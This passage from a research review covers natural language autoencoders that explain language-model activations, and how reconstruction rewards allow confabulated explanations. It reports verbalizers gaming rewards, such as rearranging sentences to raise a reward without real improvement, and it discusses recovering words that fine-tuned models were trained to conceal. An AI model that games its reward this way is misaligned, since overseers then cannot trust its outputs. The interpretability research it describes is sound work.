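In one version, every text ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of its 780 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor and uses up part of the 150-token limit.

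In another version, Claude tried to write only false statements about each snippet. A judge model later counted how many of the verbalizer's claims were plausible, which here means true of the text rather than convincing:

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |
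| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The normal and false versions ended with almost the same FVE, although the normal version made about ten times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning made the false version slightly more truthful but cut the normal version's share of plausible claims by almost two thirds.

The experimenters suggest two possible reasons why false explanations reconstruct so well. The first is that a few true words may be enough. Even when asked for falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

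The other explanation is that false claims may still vary with the text in a regular way. For a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude invented an origin in Portuguese fishing villages. If Claude tends to invent similar origins for similar crafts, the reconstructor can learn to associate fishing villages with textiles. Both explanations could be true.

A quick follow-up also changed the format, using the warm start to train the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. After reinforcement learning, the verbalizer wrote loose imitations of the text with many wrong details, but it had the same FVE (0.67) as a standard version trained alongside it. Very different kinds of text can therefore score equally well on the same reward.

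These results come from a small, older model and 20,000 training documents. Anthropic used 100,000 documents with the same model and reached an FVE of 0.75. Its NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, with 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details judged true, but its FVE was only 0.61. The two studies used different texts and judges, so the size of the gap in accuracy is uncertain, but a higher FVE doesn't guarantee more truthful explanations.

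### Later reruns and a different reconstruction reward

In September 2026, Lek, Xia and colleagues retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*). As FVE rose to about 0.75, the explanations carried more information about their particular source texts, but unsupported claims and writing defects also became more common. An index combining these two problems correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model.

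This differs from the Claude models, where the rate of false claims stayed flat. The reason isn't clear, because both the target models and the judges differ. Lek and colleagues also count a claim as unsupported if the source text neither states nor implies it, which may penalize correct claims about what the target model predicts will come next. By this measure, 76% to 93% of the claims from Anthropic's four public NLAs were unsupported or false.

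They also found that adding useful information to an explanation doesn't always increase the usual reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But the remaining two point in opposite directions, so any guess of length 1 still has an average squared error of 2, the same as without the explanation.

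Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), knowing that the activation is horizontal settles the matter, so the verbalizer earns a higher reward for including that information. The results for standard training and Flow-NLA were:

| Target model | Unsupported or false claims, standard → Flow-NLA | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on questions about the text |
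|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

Flow-NLA improved the explanations with little change in accuracy on these questions, but most claims were still unsupported or false. Its reward doesn't check claims against the text either.

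### Adding a reward for true claims

Anyone who wants to reward explanations for being true first needs to know whether reconstruction depends on the false details. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in explanations from the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This figure is a lower bound, because the method often misses information the activation contains. Paraphrasing the whole explanation also harmed the reconstruction little, but masking its content words destroyed it. Dingeto concludes that explanations mostly convey the gist of a text.

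Another experiment on Anthropic's public NLAs changed all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation at once. FVE fell by 0.39, compared with 0.10 when only the topics and style changed. The results of the two experiments are compatible if several details convey the same information, so that no single one matters much. Some of the 0.39 drop may also come from altering quotations of the last few words, which reconstruction relies on heavily.

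The same experimenter then added a fact-checking reward to an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. The reward was the share of names, numbers and similar details in the explanation that also appear in the source text. If an explanation mentions "Jake" and "17" and the text contains only "Jake", the reward is 0.5.

Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. False details were therefore not necessary for reconstruction, at least for this NLA. Judge models chose the new explanations in 84% of comparisons. But the reward depends only on exact matches, so a verbalizer can earn it by using a true name in a false sentence. A verbalizer could also raise its share by naming fewer things.

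When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the explanations contained fewer of them, mostly because they became vaguer. For a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA invented links to two other universities. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event that was "likely" in a university setting.

Training normally first and rewarding accuracy only in the last 50 steps worked better. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with only a small increase in vagueness. The main drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the target model's activations by steering.

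Dingeto instead tried rewarding claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward rose, but an independent check found no improvement. The verbalizer had only rearranged its sentences in ways that increased the reward.

### What a reader can learn from the text

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Denamganaï measured this difference by having readers pick out the true account of a conversation. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the result for a reader given evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking.

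Readers of the Qwen NLA's explanations, or of the activation itself, scored 58% to 74% when the false accounts described other conversations. A judge model reading the explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two details. The same judge scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation instead.

People who have the text of the conversation can check such details without an NLA. An NLA is more useful if it reveals something about the model that the text doesn't. Denamganaï tested one such case, in which a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

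Other tests were more successful. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, it did better reading explanations of its own activations than reading the text. The explanations therefore brought out information that the model had but didn't use when asked directly. However, performance on historical period fell after the first 100 training steps, even as reconstruction kept improving.

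*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studies models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The paper applies an NLA to the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and recovers the word in most cases.

Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to check, because nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one kind indirectly, by steering Opus 4.6 toward or away from the idea that it was being evaluated. On all six evaluations they tried, the explanations mentioned evaluation more often when the model was steered toward the idea and less often when it was steered away. This supports using the frequency of such mentions to compare conditions, but if 20% of explanations mention evaluation, that doesn't mean the model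 suspects a test 20% of the time.

They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming the important ones by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations had referred to Russian long before the reply, so the team suspected faulty training data. They later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.
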